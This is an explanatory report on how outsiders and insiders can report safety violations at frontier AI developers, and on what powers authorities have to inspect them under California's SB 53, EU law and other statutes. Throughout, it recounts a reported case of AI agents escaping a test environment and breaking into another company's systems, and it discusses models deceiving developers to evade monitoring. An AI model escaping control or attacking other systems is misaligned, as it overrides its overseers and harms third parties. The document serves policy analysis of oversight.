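# Third-party reporting and compelled inspection of safety violations at frontier AI developers

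## What is a compelled inspection of an AI developer?

A compelled inspection is an examination of a company's records, staff, products or premises that the company cannot lawfully refuse, or can refuse only by going to court. Mine inspectors and nuclear regulators have had this power for decades. The companies that train the most capable general AI models came under specific safety laws only in 2025, and those laws mostly require them to publish documents and report accidents. Who may check the documents, and with what powers, is much less settled.

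A third-party report is made when someone outside a company's management, such as a citizen, a campaign group, an employee or a foreign regulator, tells an authority about a suspected safety violation. The report can lead to a check on the company, but whether it does depends on what the person alleges, what the authority must do with the allegation, and what it can force the company to hand over.

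One case has involved most of these steps. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena and sued on 16 November. The case is pending, and no court has tested his allegations.

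### Which companies and which dangers

The main American statute is the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

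Large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause on civil penalties covers only large developers.

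New York and Illinois have copied the two thresholds in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The European Union's AI Act sets its computing threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, with some discretion either way. None of these numbers measures danger directly. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers.

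SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

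A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which let whoever copies them run the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

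Only the item on deception can apply before somebody has suffered harm. Stealing a frontier model's weights, for example, would not count as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. The definition was deliberately narrow, as an analysis for the California State Assembly lists an amendment to the bill that limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. The whistleblower part of the same law uses a wider definition, in which property damage is enough.

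The consequences showed within a year, when *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for reporting. The position is understandable, because an intrusion that injures nobody and costs under a billion dollars can meet the definition only through the item on deception.

### What a report can allege

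The simplest allegation is that a developer broke a statute, for example by releasing a model without the required transparency report or by failing to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Dates and documents, some of them public, are usually enough to show whether the allegation is true.

A report can also allege that a developer broke its own safety framework. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that does so faces a civil penalty of up to a million dollars per violation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes such an allegation by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. OpenAI's May 2026 framework commits the company to assess each new model in four risk categories, including loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three in each. The Midas Project says that OpenAI then made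 three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies, and points to assessments under its Preparedness Framework, a separate internal policy.

In this dispute, anyone can see that the tiers are missing from the published reports, but an outsider would need access to OpenAI's records or staff to find out whether it assigned tiers internally without publishing them. Whether it did may matter legally, because SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments that their frameworks call for.

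SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An investigator therefore has to find out what the company knew when it made the statement, and internal messages are the natural place to look. Bonta makes a related claim under more general law in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleging that OpenAI assured the public it had strict control over its experimental tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out.

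Dangerous conduct that breaks no rule is the hardest kind to report. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has violated nothing. Everyone else has difficulty finding an authority with a legal reason to listen. OpenAI seems to accept that the law has gaps. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had asked for a stronger version of the statute, which it once opposed. Conduct that breaks no AI rule can still break a more general law. Bonta's two claims over the Hugging Face attack rest on unfair-competition law and public nuisance, both of which apply to any business.

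### From report to remedy

After someone submits a report, an official screens it to see whether it falls within the authority's remit and is credible enough to pursue. If it passes, the authority opens a case, demands information, and may seek access to systems or people before reaching a finding. If it finds a violation, a sanction follows, which can be a fine, an order to change a practice, or a settlement. A report can fail at any of these steps, most easily at screening, and a person whose report is screened out may never learn what happened to it.

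If a law uses the word "shall", an official has a duty to act, but if it uses "may", the official can lawfully do nothing. Under a single sentence of SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review incident reports from developers and "may" review those from members of the public, who have their own reporting channel. If a developer and a bystander both report the same event, the office is required to review only the developer's report.

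Even "shall review" is a modest duty, which an official can meet by reading the report. SB 53 does not oblige the Office to open a case, and its text contains no power to demand internal records, test a model or enter a building. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, presents the law as trusting companies to manage risk and empowering government to verify their claims. The statute's wording provides less fully for verification than for trust. It gives officials material to check, but any power to force further disclosure has to come from elsewhere. The Carnegie report itself argues that California will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches government.

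Bonta's case shows the steps in practice, though it began with a public incident rather than an outsider's tip. After announcing a formal investigation, he served the subpoena around the end of September as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice also asked anyone with information about these or similar incidents to come forward. The subpoena did not mean that investigators had found a violation, as Tom's Hardware noted in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

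Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how fully the company responded. Bonta alleges that OpenAI sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, but withheld details of the full set of incidents. His office told the Los Angeles Times that the company had left "detailed questions" unanswered (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

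Bonta writes in the complaint that during the inquiry OpenAI recently admitted to his staff more than 80 occasions on which agents being tested had escaped its control. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta now wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and penalize each defendant 2,500 dollars per violation. The public record shows no inspection of the models or the premises between his demand and the lawsuit.

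### Degrees of compulsion

An authority has several tools for obtaining information, and people often use the word "inspection" for all of them. The table lists them roughly from least to most intrusive, though the details vary between legal systems.

| Instrument | What the authority gets | If the company declines |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | Whatever the company chooses to share | No direct legal penalty |
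| Binding information request | Written answers and documents by a deadline | A fine, where the statute provides for one |
| Investigative subpoena | Specified documents or testimony, before any lawsuit | The authority can ask a court to order compliance; defying the order risks contempt |
| Testimony under oath | Answers from named people, with follow-up questions | Much the same route through court; a deliberate lie can be perjury |
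| Access to the model | The chance to run its own tests | Depends on whether a statute grants such access |
| Entry to premises | Sight of machines, systems and working practices | The authority may need a court's permission |

In the United States, the permission to enter is often an administrative warrant, which a court grants for a regulatory inspection with less justification than a criminal search warrant requires.

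The company has less control over the choice of evidence with each step down the table. When it answers written questions, its lawyers choose the words. A subpoena covers the underlying documents, but company staff still search for them and decide which ones fall within the request. Investigators questioning an engineer under oath can ask something the company did not prepare for. Inspectors with access to the model can produce new evidence themselves, and inspectors on the premises may notice things they would not have known to ask about.

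The order does not strictly follow how much each power burdens a developer. A few days of remote testing may be less of a burden than a subpoena for two years of email. An authority that holds one power also does not automatically hold the milder or stronger ones. The EU has powers both to request information and to evaluate models, and how much compulsion a company faces there can also depend on how it chooses to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes official guidelines under which developers that stay outside an approved code of practice may receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate models, because regulators will understand less about their methods.

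### What there is to inspect

Inspectors at a frontier developer would mostly examine files and records rather than a physical site like a mine. The developer's most valuable asset is the model weights, a set of files that inspectors can test by running the model, without holding a copy. Source code shows how the company trained the model and what its safeguards do. Training logs record how the model developed during training. Agent logs record the actions a model took and the tools it used, and an investigator would probably want these first after an event like the Hugging Face attack.

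Test results can reveal whether a company knew of a dangerous capability before release. Computing clusters (data centres full of specialised chips) can show how much training took place and whether a supposedly isolated environment was in fact isolated. Staff can explain this evidence and say which warnings were ignored.

SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, which is useful for inspections. Much of this material would be dangerous or commercially ruinous if it leaked, so proposals for inspection often include managed access, meaning agreed limits that let inspectors check a claim without seeing unrelated secrets.

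### Audits, evaluations and incident reports

Companies and officials sometimes present other kinds of checks as inspections. An audit compares a company's conduct with a standard. It usually happens on a schedule, and the company usually pays the firm that does it. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. METR describes this as an audit of procedure, in which the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. A developer that followed a weak framework could therefore pass.

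Model evaluators, by contrast, test what a model can do and how it behaves, and may learn nothing about whether the company kept its legal promises. Good evaluation needs deep access. The EU's code of practice recommends at least twenty business days with the model before release and, where security allows, access to its internal activations and to versions with minimal safeguards. Outside evaluators normally get this access by agreement with the developer, but the same tests become part of a compelled inspection when an authority orders the developer to provide it.

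An incident report is the company's own account of an event. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours instead of 15 days. The time limit starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and the developer is the first to judge whether the event meets the definition. In the Hugging Face case, according to Bonta, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its agents when the victim told it, days later.

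## What can the public report, and what follows?

KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected the July intrusion and shut it down on its own by the time OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's testing. People outside a developer can therefore be the first to notice that something has gone wrong. California gives them a formal way to report it under section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, the part of SB 53 that deals with incidents.

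### California's incident portal

The section, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to run a reporting channel for developers and the public alike. A report must include:

- the date of the critical safety incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as one;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

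A developer can fill this in easily, but an outsider will often struggle with the second and fourth items. Hugging Face, for instance, had the date and could describe the break-in, but it would have struggled to tell from its own logs whether the agents came from a developer's internal test or from a paying customer. It would also have had trouble explaining why the event qualified. According to Mission Local, a Cal OES official said at a hearing on 10 August that, in the state's view, it did not. The same definition governs reports from the public, so an accurate report from Hugging Face would presumably have failed too.

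The channel also covers few subjects. Cal OES's portal page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lists only critical safety incidents and the periodic summaries that large developers send about internal use. It has no category for a breach of a safety framework, a misleading statement or a near miss. Someone who suspects one of those can write to the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under SB 53. His office takes information from the public through its website, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the office again invited the public to send information when it sued OpenAI.

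Cal OES has no power to inspect and no duty to review public reports, acknowledge them or tell senders what became of them. It may, but does not have to, pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Being passed on is probably the most useful thing that can happen to a public report, since some of those recipients can investigate.

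Members of the public can submit reports confidentially, according to Cal OES, and the section exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or a company cannot obtain them through an ordinary records request. Access to reports about internal use is restricted further, to staff with a specific need to know. This secrecy helps people who fear retaliation, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone at the office reads the reports.

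From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. This will be only a partial check, because a tip that nobody opened need not appear in the report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, showed nothing filed as of August 2026, as expected given the due date. Neither the register nor the portal page gives a count of submissions, and no other published count has been found, so it is unclear how many reports the portal has received.

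### Complaints in the European Union

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act is much broader. Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products on its market, including AI systems, follow the rules. The complainant need not have suffered any harm. The article does not list what a complaint must contain, so the details depend on each authority's procedures.

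The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under the procedures for that work. This duty is stronger than California's "may review" but well short of a duty to investigate, and the article gives the complainant no right to a decision.

Anyone worried about a frontier developer may struggle to get a complaint to the right authority. National authorities mostly supervise AI systems, meaning finished products, while the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the exclusive power to enforce the Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. If a citizen complains under Article 85 that a developer skipped a risk assessment for its newest model, the authority that receives the complaint probably cannot act against the developer on that point. The citizen has to hope that the authority forwards the complaint to the Commission.

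Article 89 offers a more direct route to the AI Office, but only to downstream providers, which are companies that build a general-purpose model into an AI system of their own. Their complaint must give reasons and include at least:

- the point of contact of the model's provider;
- the relevant facts, the provisions at issue, and why the complainant thinks the provider infringed them;
- any other information the complainant considers relevant, including what it gathered on its own initiative.

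A firm that sells a legal research tool built on GPT-6 Astra could complain to the AI Office under Article 89 as a downstream provider. A campaign group, an academic, a ChatGPT user or a business that only uses somebody else's AI product has no such right, though any of them can still write to the Office. Favouring downstream providers makes some sense, because they work with the model every day and may hold technical documents that the public never sees. But they also depend on the developer for their own product, which gives them a good reason not to complain.

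### The duty to follow a published framework

The best-documented allegations from outsiders so far concern safety frameworks, which Cal OES's portal does not cover. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists ten subjects that these legally binding frameworks must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures for reducing risk, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification.

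The company decides how demanding its promises are. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A complainant therefore has to find a promise specific enough that the company can be shown to have broken it, which gives a cautious company a reason to avoid specific promises.

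Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that this has already happened at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher says the framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them, while the company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained outside the law's scope. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog that made the allegations against OpenAI, so this is a campaigner's interpretation.

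### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The promise at issue, made in its Preparedness Framework, was to apply special safeguards to models with "High" cybersecurity capability. The safeguards were supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. In the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI wrote that this was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". It applied the label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

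The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the safeguards against misalignment in place before release. Its evidence was mostly OpenAI's system card. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 of the card that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI considers the extra safeguards necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

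The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out the ability, since an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion.

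OpenAI's reading is hard to accept in full, because the company announced the limiting condition in the report that accompanied the model. But the critics could not show that the model had long-range autonomy, which is the fact that matters on OpenAI's reading. A representative of the Attorney General told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

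The issue came up again in July, after the Hugging Face attack, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. If they were right, an outsider reading system cards would have been even less likely to find the problem.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The September allegations concern the risk tiers in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May and designates as its official framework under SB 53. Its four risk categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The allegations cover the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reported that the system cards had no sections matching the four categories and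 did not mention the tiers.

OpenAI's wording is looser than the allegation suggests. The company commits to estimating risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except those related to AI self-improvement, and it has written no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI could argue that it never promised to publish a number in every category for every model.

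OpenAI would find other passages harder to explain away. It states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons-related risks, cyber offence and loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable. It also says it documents the results in the transparency report that SB 53 requires and publishes details in system cards or other reporting at launch. If it did all this for Astra, it should be able to point to a loss-of-control result.

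OpenAI pointed instead to its Preparedness Framework, under which it had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. It told Forlini that this framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. It had earlier described the newer document similarly, as applying relevant parts of the older approach to regulatory obligations.

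This answer is reasonable on cyber risk, where the substance of an assessment exists under another name. It is weaker on loss of control, for which the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment, according to the Midas Project. The two documents do overlap on self-improvement, which OpenAI assesses under the older framework and counts as a source of loss of control in the newer one. But the overlap doesn't cover deception or the evasion of oversight, the dangers that the July attack had just made prominent.

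On the public evidence, the Midas Project has shown that the tiers are missing and has a decent argument that some result on loss of control should have appeared. It is for the Attorney General and the courts to decide whether the omission violates SB 53, and no official response to the September allegations appears to have been published. The closest to one is in the November complaint, part of the pending case over the Hugging Face attack, where the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

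### Missing documents and missing safeguards

The claim that the tiers are missing is easy to check because OpenAI's promise and the tiers' absence are both public. OpenAI could quickly refute it by linking to the tiers.

Outsiders can't see whether a safeguard is missing. They have only the developer's description of it, and whether the safeguard was required may depend on a test that the developer designed and ran. Even a visible failure, such as agents escaping from a test environment, proves little, because the safeguard may have been absent or may have been present but ineffective. Determining which requires logs, configuration records or a firsthand witness.

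Some cases fall in between. Gallagher recounts that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework in August 2025 that barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Outsiders could see the mismatch because xAI had committed to a number and a score was available. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

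Google gave its critics less evidence. In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, and the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That may be right, but confirming it would require Google's records.

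Reports from the public will tend to be about paperwork. These reports can still be useful because a missing assessment gives an authority a specific reason to ask whether anyone carried one out. But an authority will wait a long time if it relies on outsiders to prove a dangerous omission. A company that publishes vague promises and few results will also attract fewer complaints than a more open one.

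### Campaigns and rivals

The obvious drawback of open channels is that people with their own agendas will use them. The Midas Project exists to put pressure on AI companies. Competitors have commercial motives, and Article 89 lets a downstream provider complain about a model even if it develops competing models itself. AI companies already take their disputes to regulators. Russell reported in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that OpenAI had asked Bonta to investigate allegations that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were working together against it. That complaint was about competition, but a company could make a similar one about safety.

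A campaign can also focus attention on one developer while its competitors do much the same thing. OpenAI's spokesperson made this complaint about the state, saying that its lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Motive is a poor reason to reject a report, though. The tiers are missing from the Astra system card no matter who reports it, and a rival may be better placed than a citizen to spot a technical violation. The practical concern is the official time that bad reports take up, which screening can limit. Article 89 already screens complaints partly by requiring complainants to identify the provision and give reasons. Cal OES can decline to review a public report, so many bad reports could not force it to investigate, but they could make a good one easy to miss.

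Authorities could also ask for sworn statements, which would expose anyone who knowingly lied to a penalty. The Midas Project could safely swear that a system card contained no risk tiers on a given date, but not that OpenAI had failed to install a safeguard, because it has no way of knowing that. If the oath covered the violation itself, it would deter honest outsiders as well as dishonest ones. An oath limited to what the person saw or read, with inferences set out separately, would deter fabrication while discouraging far fewer honest reports. Congress will face the same choice if it takes up the public reporting channel in the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill.

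Without a count of submissions to California's portal or a breakdown of who sent them, neither side can show how serious the problem is in practice. The portal may be used mostly by campaigns, mostly by rivals, or by hardly anyone.

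## What protects an insider who reports?

An employee of a frontier developer can often confirm or rule out what outsiders suspect. The people who prepared OpenAI's system cards, for instance, know whether anyone assigned the missing risk tiers and where the results are. That knowledge helps even an authority with subpoena power, because outside investigators have to describe the documents they want in general terms. An insider can tell them the name of the test, the week it ran and the internal channel where engineers argued about it.

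Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar argument for a federal whistleblower bill, saying that employees have "firsthand knowledge" of practices that may endanger the public (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). Employees can also be mistaken or have a grudge, so an authority still has to check the record they point to.

Insiders who report risk losing their jobs and often shares worth more than their salaries. Some also depend on their employer for a visa, and the company can sue them over trade secrets. Seemingly minor choices in how the law is drafted determine how much of this risk it removes.

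### The disputes of 2024

Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company and from disclosing that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, suggests that the practice went back to 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

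Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, left in April 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put about 85% of his family's net worth at risk, an amount news outlets estimated at 1.7 to 2 million dollars. Vox published OpenAI's exit terms on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI later released most former employees from the promise.

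On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism of the company over risks, to create anonymous reporting channels and not to retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks. Existing law mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, so it gave little help to the signatories, who were worried about risks that were not illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

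In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that the agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. They used securities law because no AI law covered such complaints. The Commission has not disclosed whether it acted. OpenAI has since published an internal policy that forbids retaliation, but according to AIWI's preliminary review, the policy's protections may not be legally binding.

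### Who may report, and about what

Two California laws now protect employees who report violations. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, covers any employee in any industry who reports a violation of law. SB 53 made that protection more useful. A large developer now violates a statute if it breaks its safety framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, so section 1102.5 protects any of its employees who report it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, treats this as SB 53's major success on whistleblowing.

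The newer section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code (text on FindLaw) also protects employees who report dangers that break no law. It applies only to "covered employees", the staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents.

| Law | People it protects | Does it cover a lawful danger? | Belief it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | All employees | No | Reasonable cause |
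| SB 53's added section | Covered employees | Yes, if it amounts to a catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for breaches of the AI Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, and some helpers and relatives | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of the rules | Reasonable grounds |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Yes | Reasonable belief |
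| Illinois's general law | Employees | Yes | Good faith |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Yes, if there was no appropriate response to it | Reasonable belief |

It is unclear how many people count as covered employees in California. LawAI notes that the category could include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, or only the few people who assess catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility. An engineer who maintains training software, for example, might come across an alarming test result. If the result shows a violation, California's general whistleblower law protects a report. If it shows only a danger, the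 engineer is protected only if "covered" is read broadly.

The danger must also be very large. A risk of 49 deaths does not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, even a huge one. According to LawAI, New York's general law covers a risk of serious harm to even one person. An AI researcher who has to estimate deaths before knowing whether SB 53 applies may well decide to keep quiet.

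Contractors are the other large gap in California. Developers often use them to attack models to find weaknesses and to run safety evaluations, but neither layer of Californian law protects them unless a court decides that a long-term contractor was really an employee. The federal bill would cover contractors, but it would still leave out many staff of independent evaluation groups, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. These staff may see that a developer published only its flattering test results, but they work for the evaluation group rather than the developer, often under an unpaid partnership.

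The EU protects the widest range of people. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states have written into national law, to breaches of the Act. The Directive does not protect reports of dangers in general, but this matters less than it would in California. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a danger that a company has neglected will often be a breach. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it, which might include splitting a training run to stay below the Act's computing threshold.

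New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws are not yet in force, so insiders there depend on general employment law. That law is broader than SB 53 in one respect. Illinois's general statute, as described in LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, protects any employee in the state who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, without SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths. Once the frontier laws take effect, employees will also be able to report breaches of them as violations of law under the general statutes.

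None of these laws requires the whistleblower to be right. "Reasonable cause" means that the facts available to the employee would justify the belief, even if an investigation later disproves it. SB 53 is inconsistent, because an employee needs only good faith to use a large developer's anonymous internal channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. LawAI notes that an employee with an honest but thinly supported worry may therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the retaliation section if the company identifies and fires them.

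### Where a report may go

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who takes a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over that employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to anyone else, including those made to Cal OES through its incident portal. An employee who reports a violation to Cal OES can rely on the general law, which covers disclosures to any government agency. But a covered employee who uses the portal to warn of a danger that breaks no law appears to have no protection under either law, and would be safer writing to the Attorney General.

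The Attorney General runs a hotline that covered employees may use. According to LawAI, his office is supposed to refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation, but has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore be protected from dismissal while the danger goes unaddressed. The Attorney General must also report periodically to the Legislature and the Governor on the disclosures he has reviewed from covered employees. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what he must leave out, including anything that would compromise a company's trade secrets or an employee's confidentiality.

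A large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on its investigation. Officers and directors receive the disclosures and the company's responses at least quarterly, but an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a workplace notice or by sending one each year that staff acknowledge. Luskin (2025) credits the law with these features but argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that its protections fall short.

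The EU's AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. An insider can write in any official EU language without giving a name, then return through an encrypted mailbox to read replies and answer questions. This lets an investigator ask which log file a report refers to, for example, which is usually impossible with an anonymous tip. For the tool's first eight months, the Directive did not protect people who reported only breaches of the AI Act. It now does, and it treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority.

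Anonymity has limits in every jurisdiction. If only four people saw a test result, the company will have few people to suspect. A European court may also be unable to reinstate a researcher in San Francisco who is fired for reporting to the AI Office.

### Proof, remedies and confidentiality agreements

Companies rarely say that they fired someone for reporting a risk. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation.

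SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who sues must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that protected activity was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the more demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The EU Directive favors employees even more. Once the employee shows that they made a report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must justify its decision.

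An employee in California can also ask for a temporary order before trial, such as one that keeps them in the job. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53. That is too little to deter a large developer, so any deterrence has to come from the employee's own lawsuit.

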